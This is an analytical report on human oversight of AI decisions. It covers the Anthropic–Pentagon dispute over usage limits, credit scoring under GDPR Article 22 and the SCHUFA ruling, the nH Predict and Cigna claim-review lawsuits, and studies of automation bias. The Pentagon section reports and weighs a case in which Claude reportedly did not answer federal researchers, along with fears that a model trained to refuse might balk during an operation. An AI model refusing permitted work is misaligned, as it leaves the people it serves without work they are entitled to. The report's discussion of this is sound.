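On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings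 in favour of the executive.

### What a supplier knows

Neither court had to decide who should set the limits on a military AI system. Anthropic's case for setting them itself rests partly on its technical knowledge. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Civilian suppliers commonly make statements of this kind. Makers of medical software, for example, state which patients a product is for.

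Still, a company's knowledge of its product's weaknesses is a better reason to require it to disclose them than to let it forbid a use. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and officers know more than Anthropic does about the conditions in which a weapon will operate. Those officers could read Anthropic's test results and decide that the risk was acceptable for, say, intercepting missiles over an empty sea.

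The ban on mass surveillance had less to do with reliability. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but an AI company has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

A better argument for Anthropic is that nobody should have to sell a product for a purpose they think is wrong. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. case, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

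### What a government needs

The institute's main argument is that those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not Amodei. The institute also says that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

This is a good reason for elected officials to have the final say over military operations. It is a weaker reason to let the department set all the limits, because voters can punish only the decisions they hear about. NPR called the GAO's review a rare look at how the Pentagon develops these projects, and that review covered only ten of them.

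The government also needs tools that work when soldiers rely on them. How much Anthropic's limits threatened this depends on whether they were written into a contract or trained into the model. Contract terms cannot make a model stop working, and Anthropic could not even see whether the Pentagon was complying with them. But a model can be trained to refuse, and the D.C. majority gave weight to an incident in which Claude did not answer researchers at a federal agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

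That fear is reasonable, but the incident is weak evidence for it. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. Testing before deployment should also find many refusals, though probably not all. Judge Katsas worried at the oral argument that the model would remain unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same worry applies to every other supplier's models.

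Michael had a stronger complaint about a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If so, the department was right to object, because no commander under attack should have to wait for a company to answer the phone. The two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance.

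But a good reason to reject a supplier's terms isn't necessarily a good reason to blacklist the supplier. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI company. The D.C. majority's best reply was that removing Claude system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, so the Secretary could choose a clean break. That justifies removing Claude from military systems, but not Hegseth's original announcement, which would have stopped a contractor from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

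### Other suppliers and the "lawful use" clause

The Pentagon also asked other AI companies to allow all lawful uses. In the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so his view needs independent support.

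Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, a technical safeguard could block a request. It would also expose the supplier more under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, because software that blocks a lawful military task changes how the product works. Google is subject to the same January order on contract wording. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

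One company's refusal may change little about what the military does when several suppliers are available. If Anthropic won't supply a model for an autonomous weapon, the department can ask a competitor that will, even if the competitor's model is less reliable. Only a rule that applies to every supplier would prevent this.

### What Congress could settle

An "all lawful uses" clause leaves the limits to the law, and American law places few limits on autonomous weapons beyond the general law of war. Directive 3000.09 is department policy. An official who fields an autonomous weapon without the approvals the directive requires breaks the department's rules, but it is doubtful that a supplier could call the use unlawful for that reason alone.

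Congress could change this by writing the directive's requirements into a statute. The Congressional Research Service lists that option, along with further reporting duties and limits on funding for particular uses. A weapon without the required approvals would then fall outside the "lawful use" clause in every supplier's contract, and a later secretary could not waive the rule by memo.

A law that sets only who must approve a weapon and what they must report largely avoids the usual objection that technology changes faster than legislation. Mass surveillance would need separate legislation because the directive doesn't cover it. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable those models must be, although some members had introduced bills.

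## Where the human stands in a decision, and what counts as real review

A bank or an insurer that uses AI, like the armed forces, has to choose where in a decision to place people, and that choice affects which mistakes they can catch. Under the law, it increasingly matters whether those people have any real influence on the result.

### Five positions for one loan

Suppose a joiner asks her bank for €15,000 to buy a van. The bank's software scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal below 50. She scores 38 because her salary stopped in March, which the software treats as a sign that she lost her job. In fact she left to work for herself, and has a signed contract for a year's work. The table shows five positions the bank could give a person in this decision.

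| Position | What the person does | What the person can catch | What the person will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | A loan officer reads her file, looks at the score and decides | The reason her salary stopped, if he phones her | That the software treats all newly self-employed people this way |
| Approving each output | The software drafts a refusal, which goes out once an employee approves it | A mistake on the screen, such as a debt listed twice | The contract, which is not on the screen |
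| Watching and intervening | The software sends refusals itself, while a supervisor watches a live display and can stop them | A sudden jump in refusals after one employer's salary data fail to load | A single wrong refusal that looks like the rest |
| Reviewing on appeal | The joiner complains, and a reviewer reopens her case | The contract, because she will send it | Wrong refusals that nobody challenges, and wrong approvals |
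| Supervising totals | An analyst compares refusals and repayments every month | That the bank refuses the newly self-employed more often, although those who get loans repay as well as anyone | That this particular joiner has a contract |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. In the first two positions, the bank can't refuse the joiner until someone acts, but in the third, it refuses her unless someone steps in. If half the staff were ill, her application would wait in the first two positions, but in the third the software would refuse her as usual. Baum and Laux are right that the person's role changes more fundamentally than an older scale of automation suggests, which puts these arrangements at neighbouring levels, as if the second merely gave the machine slightly more authority.

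They also argue that the length of a delay matters less than whether the person can act before the decision takes effect. If the bank holds all refusals overnight, a supervisor can still approve the joiner's loan in the morning, but an analyst who reads the same refusals a week later can only improve future decisions. Some systems, such as emergency braking in a car, act too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can control them only by setting limits beforehand. The bank could also set limits, for example by forbidding automatic refusals when an applicant's salary stopped within the past six months.

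An employee who approves 400 refusals a day may catch fewer errors than an analyst who looks at the totals once a month, even though requiring approval for each decision sounds safer than giving someone the power to stop the system. The phrase "in the loop" makes this easy to overlook. Wilson and colleagues point out that a friend who keeps you in the loop is giving you information, and neither of you expects you to act on it.

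A person's position in a decision also doesn't determine how independent their judgement is. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A loan officer who reads bank statements could, but after ten years of working with the software's scores, he may have learned to see any break in salary as a danger sign. He would then repeat the software's mistake even when he disagrees with a particular score. Baum and Laux give a similar example of a hospital doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the warning system she is supposed to check.

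The joiner is best protected if the bank combines an appeal with supervision of the totals, because she can present her contract on appeal and an analyst can see the pattern in the totals. The analyst should preferably not also approve loans, since people are poor judges of a process they run themselves. Even a good analyst won't know whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of them, though some of those loans would go bad.

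### "Based solely" and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a bank might think it can avoid the article by having an employee sign every refusal. The main ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the company involved.

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

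The CJEU had to determine whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 has three conditions, which are that there is a decision, that it is based solely on automated processing, and that it has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It held that when a lender draws this strongly on a score, the agency's scoring is already a decision under Article 22.

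The court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the details that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't give them because it didn't have them.

The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The court held that a law authorising such decisions must provide these protections too. If the joiner's bank bought her score from an agency and refused nearly everyone below 50, a loan officer's signature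 would not exempt the agency's scoring from Article 22.

The court did not decide OQ's own case. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for using it.

How often a lender follows a score is an imperfect sign of whether anyone reviews it. Suppose the same 1,000 applicants, all with scores below 50, apply to two banks. At the first, a loan officer checks every file carefully and refuses 950. At the second, an officer signs all 1,000 refusals without reading them. The refusal rates of 95% and 100% look similar, and both banks could well be drawing "strongly" on the score, but 50 people get a loan only at the first bank. The ruling is more useful for identifying scores that carry a lot of weight than for distinguishing careful reviewers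 from careless ones.

The ruling's implications are also less clear when a bank produces its own score, because the gap that worried the court arose from the use of a separate agency. The main issue is then probably whether the loan officer's involvement was real. European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

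### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider reform of the EU's digital rules. One change was meant to clarify that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

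The member states seem to have resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) described a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to remove them. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22, which suggests but doesn't prove that the Council left the article alone. Talks with the European Parliament would start only once its members had agreed on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 therefore continues to apply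 during the negotiations.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The test is an improvement in one respect, because signing off a decision without reading it clearly doesn't count as meaningful involvement. But Parliament also relaxed the rules, so companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

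The word "meaningful" is vague, and ministers can make regulations about what counts, so a future government could set a demanding standard or a very low one.

Both the EU and the UK approaches give companies an incentive to claim that a human made the decision. A bank that admits its decisions are automated takes on extra duties towards the applicant, which it can avoid by saying a human decided. Wilson and colleagues worry that applicants who are told a human decided may learn very little about how the decision was made. Regulators can reduce the problem by asking for evidence of what the reviewer did, such as which documents they opened and how often they changed the result.

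### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act doesn't depend on whether a decision was solely automated. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is generally a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the provider of the joiner's scoring tool will have to design it for human oversight. Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing it must be enabled to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

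- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26(2) then requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

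Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared overseer on the loop may therefore protect people better than the person in the loop whom Article 22 seems to call for. They argue that the wording of Article 22 requires only that a human be present, while Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. This is persuasive when comparing a diligent supervisor with an employee who clicks "approve" all day. It is less persuasive for the joiner, who wants someone to hear about her contract, because an overseer could do everything listed in Article 14 without speaking to an applicant.

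Article 14 also concerns what people are able to do, so the provider can comply by supplying a working override button even if nobody at the bank has time to use it. The duty to provide "necessary support" might include enough staff, but the Act doesn't specify how long a review should take.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Health insurers may use AI in the process, but the professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still approve care automatically, which makes sense because a patient whose treatment is approved has little to appeal.

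Another California law, signed in September 2026, concerns firing decisions made only by AI. The word "only" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as too slow, and his manager dismisses him with one click. A law against firing by AI alone would do little for him if that click is enough to make the decision hers, but it could save his job if she first has to find out that the conveyor belt kept breaking down and slowing him.

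### Four conditions for real review

These laws have different aims, but one can work out what a real review needs by asking what would stop the loan officer from correcting the joiner's score.

The most obvious obstacle is a lack of *authority*, for example if bank policy forbids any loan to someone who scores below 40. The officer may also have formal authority but be unable to use it, if an override needs signatures from two managers who never respond to requests.

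He also needs information beyond the score. If his screen shows just "38: refuse", he can only agree or guess. He needs her bank statements, some idea of why the score is low, the tool's error rate for people like her, and a way to contact her. An explanation of the score is less useful if it only repeats the software's mistake. The explanation "Income ended in March", for example, is accurate but would probably make him more confident in the wrong answer.

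The *time* condition is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose two reviewers each work seven hours a day and have to review 1,000 cases a day between them. Without breaks, they have 14 hours, or about 50 seconds per case. That is enough time to notice a wrong name, but not to read three months of bank statements or phone the joiner. If a call takes ten minutes, the reviewers could make 84 calls and would have no time for the other 916 cases.

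Reviewers can spend longer on difficult cases if most cases are easy. If 900 take 20 seconds each, the reviewers have 32,400 seconds left for the other 100, or nearly five and a half minutes per case. But somebody has to identify those 100, and the joiner's application looks easy to anyone who sees only a low score and a missing salary. Giving every case six minutes would take 100 hours a day, so the bank would need 15 reviewers instead of two. A bank that doesn't want to pay for them may still have good reasons to automate, but it shouldn't claim that a person reviews every case.

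The last condition is *freedom from penalty for disagreeing*. An employer could openly count overrides against its staff, but the penalty is often less direct. If the loan officer lends to the joiner against the software's advice and she defaults, his manager will ask why. If he wrongly refuses her, she takes her business elsewhere and nobody at the bank learns it was a mistake. An officer who cares about his career will learn to agree with low scores even if the bank has no target.

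An employer must still be able to correct a reviewer who overrides the software badly. It can do so fairly by having someone else check a sample of the reviewer's decisions, including agreements with the software, and judging the reviewer on whether those decisions were sound. If it checks only the overrides, agreeing with the software becomes safer for the reviewer than overriding it.

All four conditions are necessary, because a reviewer who lacks any one of them can't reliably reach a different result from the machine's. They are not sufficient, since a person with plenty of time and complete freedom can still trust the machine too much. They still help in judging a company's claim that a human decides, as two disputes about American health insurers show.

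### nH Predict and the cost of disagreeing

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or a similar facility after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health insurance to older people.

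In 2023 the health news site STAT, drawing on internal documents and former employees, reported that naviHealth had set targets for how closely patients' stays should match the algorithm's estimates. The target was reportedly within 3% of the estimate at first, and the company later narrowed it to 1%. For an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours.

If the reporting is accurate, the staff failed the fourth condition even if they had full access to the medical records and unlimited time. A case manager who thought a patient with a broken hip needed another week could say so, but at some risk to her own performance record. If managers measured the target as an average over many patients, she could sometimes allow one patient extra days because another had gone home early, but one patient's care would still depend on how quickly another recovered.

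Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and knew that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. That figure is based on the share of denials that were reversed on appeal, and according to the complaint, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of how often denials in general are wrong. It does suggest that many patients who accepted a denial might have won an appeal.

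UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and describes the tool as a guide that helps care providers and families plan what support a patient will need. It also says the lawsuit has no merit.

The alleged targets weaken this answer. A tool can officially be a guide and still determine the decision in most cases if staff have to explain every departure from it. But a target for the length of stays doesn't prove that anyone denied a particular patient care she needed. To establish that, the court would need individual files, and preferably a comparison of how often staff departed from the estimate before and after the target became stricter.

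In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise. The ruling did not establish that the allegations were true.

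### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The main issue at Cigna, another large insurer, was how little time doctors spent on each claim. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted as a reason for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to one of Cigna's doctors to deny. Doctors could sign off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

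At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. Even the hurried reviewers with 50 seconds per case would have needed more than 4,000 hours. The average could include a few careful reviews, but not many. If the doctors had spent no time on 99% of the claims, they would have had two minutes for each of the rest.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, covered a limited number of common, relatively inexpensive tests and procedures, and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

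The first point, even if true, doesn't help Cigna much, because a doctor who doesn't open the file isn't reviewing it, whether a neural network or a plain list of codes selected the claim. The point that the patients had already been treated is stronger, because a wrong denial then costs money but doesn't directly delay care. But a patient who gets an unexpected bill for a blood test may well avoid the next test.

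There is also a reasonable case for denying some claims automatically. If a plan excludes a test, a doctor who spends ten minutes on the file will reach the same result as the software. Cigna could then say openly that a rule decided the claim. Judging whether a test was medically necessary is different, because an unusual symptom in the patient's file might justify a test that the list of codes doesn't allow.

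Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that the company promised them a doctor's judgement on medical necessity but gave them an algorithm's. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. As in the UnitedHealth case, the ruling did not decide whether the patients could prove their allegations.

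## How well people catch machine errors, and what improves it

A reviewer who has the authority, information and time she needs, and nothing to fear from disagreeing, can still miss most of the machine's mistakes. She will also overturn some correct results. Whether her review helps depends on how the mistakes she corrects compare with the correct results she overturns.

### When review lowers the error rate

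In the notation used earlier, the machine gets a share e of cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but overturns a share f of the correct results. The error rate after her review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − c) stands for the errors she misses and (1 − e)f for the errors she introduces.

Suppose the benefits office has software that decides 5% of claims wrongly, and a caseworker who reviews every claim catches 40% of the software's errors but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 claims, the software gets 500 wrong. The caseworker corrects 200 of those but wrongly overturns 190 correct decisions, which leaves 490 errors. Reviewing all 10,000 claims has reduced the total by ten errors and lowered the error rate from 5% to 4.9%.

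If the office then buys better software that is wrong only 1% of the time, the same caseworker corrects 40 of the 100 errors and makes 198 correct results wrong. That leaves 258 errors, or about 2.6%, so her review has more than doubled the error rate.

The caseworker reduces errors overall only if she corrects more than she introduces, which happens when the software's error rate, e, is above f / (c + f). For her, that threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%.

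The model counts all mistakes equally, which is often unreasonable. With the better software, review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are on average about five times as serious as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true if she mostly corrects wrongful refusals of rent money and her own mistakes are mostly small overpayments. The model also leaves out what the office learns from her corrections. If many of them concern people who were in hospital, the provider may be able to fix the fault for everyone.

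A bigger weakness is that the model treats c and f as fixed. In practice, the share of errors a person catches depends on how often errors occur, how well she knows the work, and what the machine showed her before she decided.

### People and AI together, on average

To find out whether reviewers improve on a machine, researchers have to test the people alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that did this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Wilson and colleagues take their discouraging average from this review. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread of results (the standard deviation). A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but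 worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, beating the people's own results by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. Their AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, oversight will tend to work worst on tasks that AI does better than an organisation's staff,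 which are the tasks it has most reason to buy AI for.

The technology in those experiments is now dated, since most of them did not involve generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers found by late October 2026. It found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

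The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many participants probably used models that developers have since replaced. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies and reached similar results, so the earlier loss is unlikely to have been specific to older systems.

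These figures are somewhat encouraging for an office that must have a caseworker decide each claim, because AI usually helped people do better. They are much less encouraging for an office that already relies on software and wants to add a person to catch its errors.

### Automation bias in reading scans

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's wrong suggestions and miss what it fails to flag. Some of the clearest measurements of this bias come from radiology, because researchers can often check a person's reading of an image against a tissue sample or a later scan.

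*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

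The inexperienced readers caught about 20% of the errors and overturned about 20% of the correct suggestions. With 30% of suggestions wrong, their final error rate would be about 38%, which is worse than following every suggestion. The very experienced readers would reach about 29%, slightly better than the suggestions alone. The standard for an error is strict, because a reader who rates an image one step too high has not necessarily missed a cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

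A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas on breast screening images. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with the tool six weeks later. Fourteen of the cases were cancers the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the tool and only 39% with it, although having seen the images before should, if anything, have helped. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked around these images slightly less when using the tool. The lack of a mark was enough to make them miss cancers, even though the tool had given no false information about a particular spot.

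On 14 cases without cancer that the tool had wrongly marked, however, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39% of the time) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers concluded developers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

How well people catch machine errors probably depends on their experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, some with false AI alarms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the falsely marked cases unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it. Each group had only 30 readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

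Radiologists can still be more accurate with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers examined mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate on average with an approved AI tool. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a test set in which nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers the tool had missed, a much higher share than in ordinary screening. A tool that is usually right can improve average accuracy while making its own mistakes harder to catch. A hospital that relies on radiologists to check the tool should therefore not assume they will catch as many of its misses as they would without it.

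### Rare failures and lost skills

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same now applies to people who supervise AI.

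Part of the problem is attention. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In the model, this means that the share of errors caught (c) may fall as the software's error rate (e) falls. If the benefits office's better software also leads the caseworker to catch 20% of errors instead of 40%, the office's final error rate rises from 2.6% to about 2.8%. The increase is small only because her review was already adding more errors than it removed.

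The other part is skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel, that doctors carried out without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool's introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

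A fall of six percentage points is worrying, because each missed growth is a lost chance to prevent cancer. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. It also covers only a few months, so it can't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice. The result is a good reason to test reviewers occasionally without the machine, but it does not establish that using AI generally makes experts less skilled.

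### When agreeing is the safe choice

People may also follow a machine's recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks this fits the idea that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

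More public attention doesn't necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that shortly before they faced re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon after the election. Their decisions didn't get noticeably better, as there was little change in how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

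Training on automation bias might help a caseworker who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one who knows the score is wrong and is afraid to say so.

### Overriding the machine when it is right

The model's other quantity, f, gets less attention than automation bias, but it accounted for much of the harm in the bail system studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). As noted earlier, a minority of judges in that study outperformed the algorithm. Between 2016 and early 2020, judges in a large American city overrode the algorithm's recommendations in 18% of cases, and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

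A judge who overrides the algorithm may want to release more people than its designers did, so an override is not automatically a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants but chose them by risk score. Judges' choices led to more missed court dates and new arrests than the algorithm's did, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

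In a survey, the less successful judges put far more weight than the successful ones on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and money. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results apply to a hurried system. The judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who spent half an hour with each defendant might do better, but we can't tell from this study.

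The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" system used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

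Participants followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the generic system they favoured men, and with the fair one the gender gap disappeared, although a bias by nationality remained. They followed neither system closely, choosing the applicant it clearly favoured only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and the generic system still shifted their choices towards its recommendations.

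The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because participants earned more if their chosen applicant did well and nothing for being fair. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. But employers also reward recruiters for results, and in follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

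### Screeners who did catch faulty scores

There is also evidence that people catch errors at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who answer a child-protection hotline and decide which reports to investigate. Because of a software fault, the risk scores they saw were sometimes wrong. The staff did change their decisions after the scores were introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring them. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

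This is better evidence about real work than a laboratory experiment, since the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs and didn't know which scores were faulty. However, the evidence comes from one agency and an older kind of tool. Screeners also know what the caller has reported, so they can compare the score with that. An overseer who sees only the applicant characteristics that the AI has already used, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, has much less information to check the AI's output against.

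### Green's objection to oversight rules

In a 2022 study, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on the experiments available at the time, he argued that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. The same study led to his worry, mentioned earlier, that an agency can use a nominal reviewer to justify a flawed algorithm.

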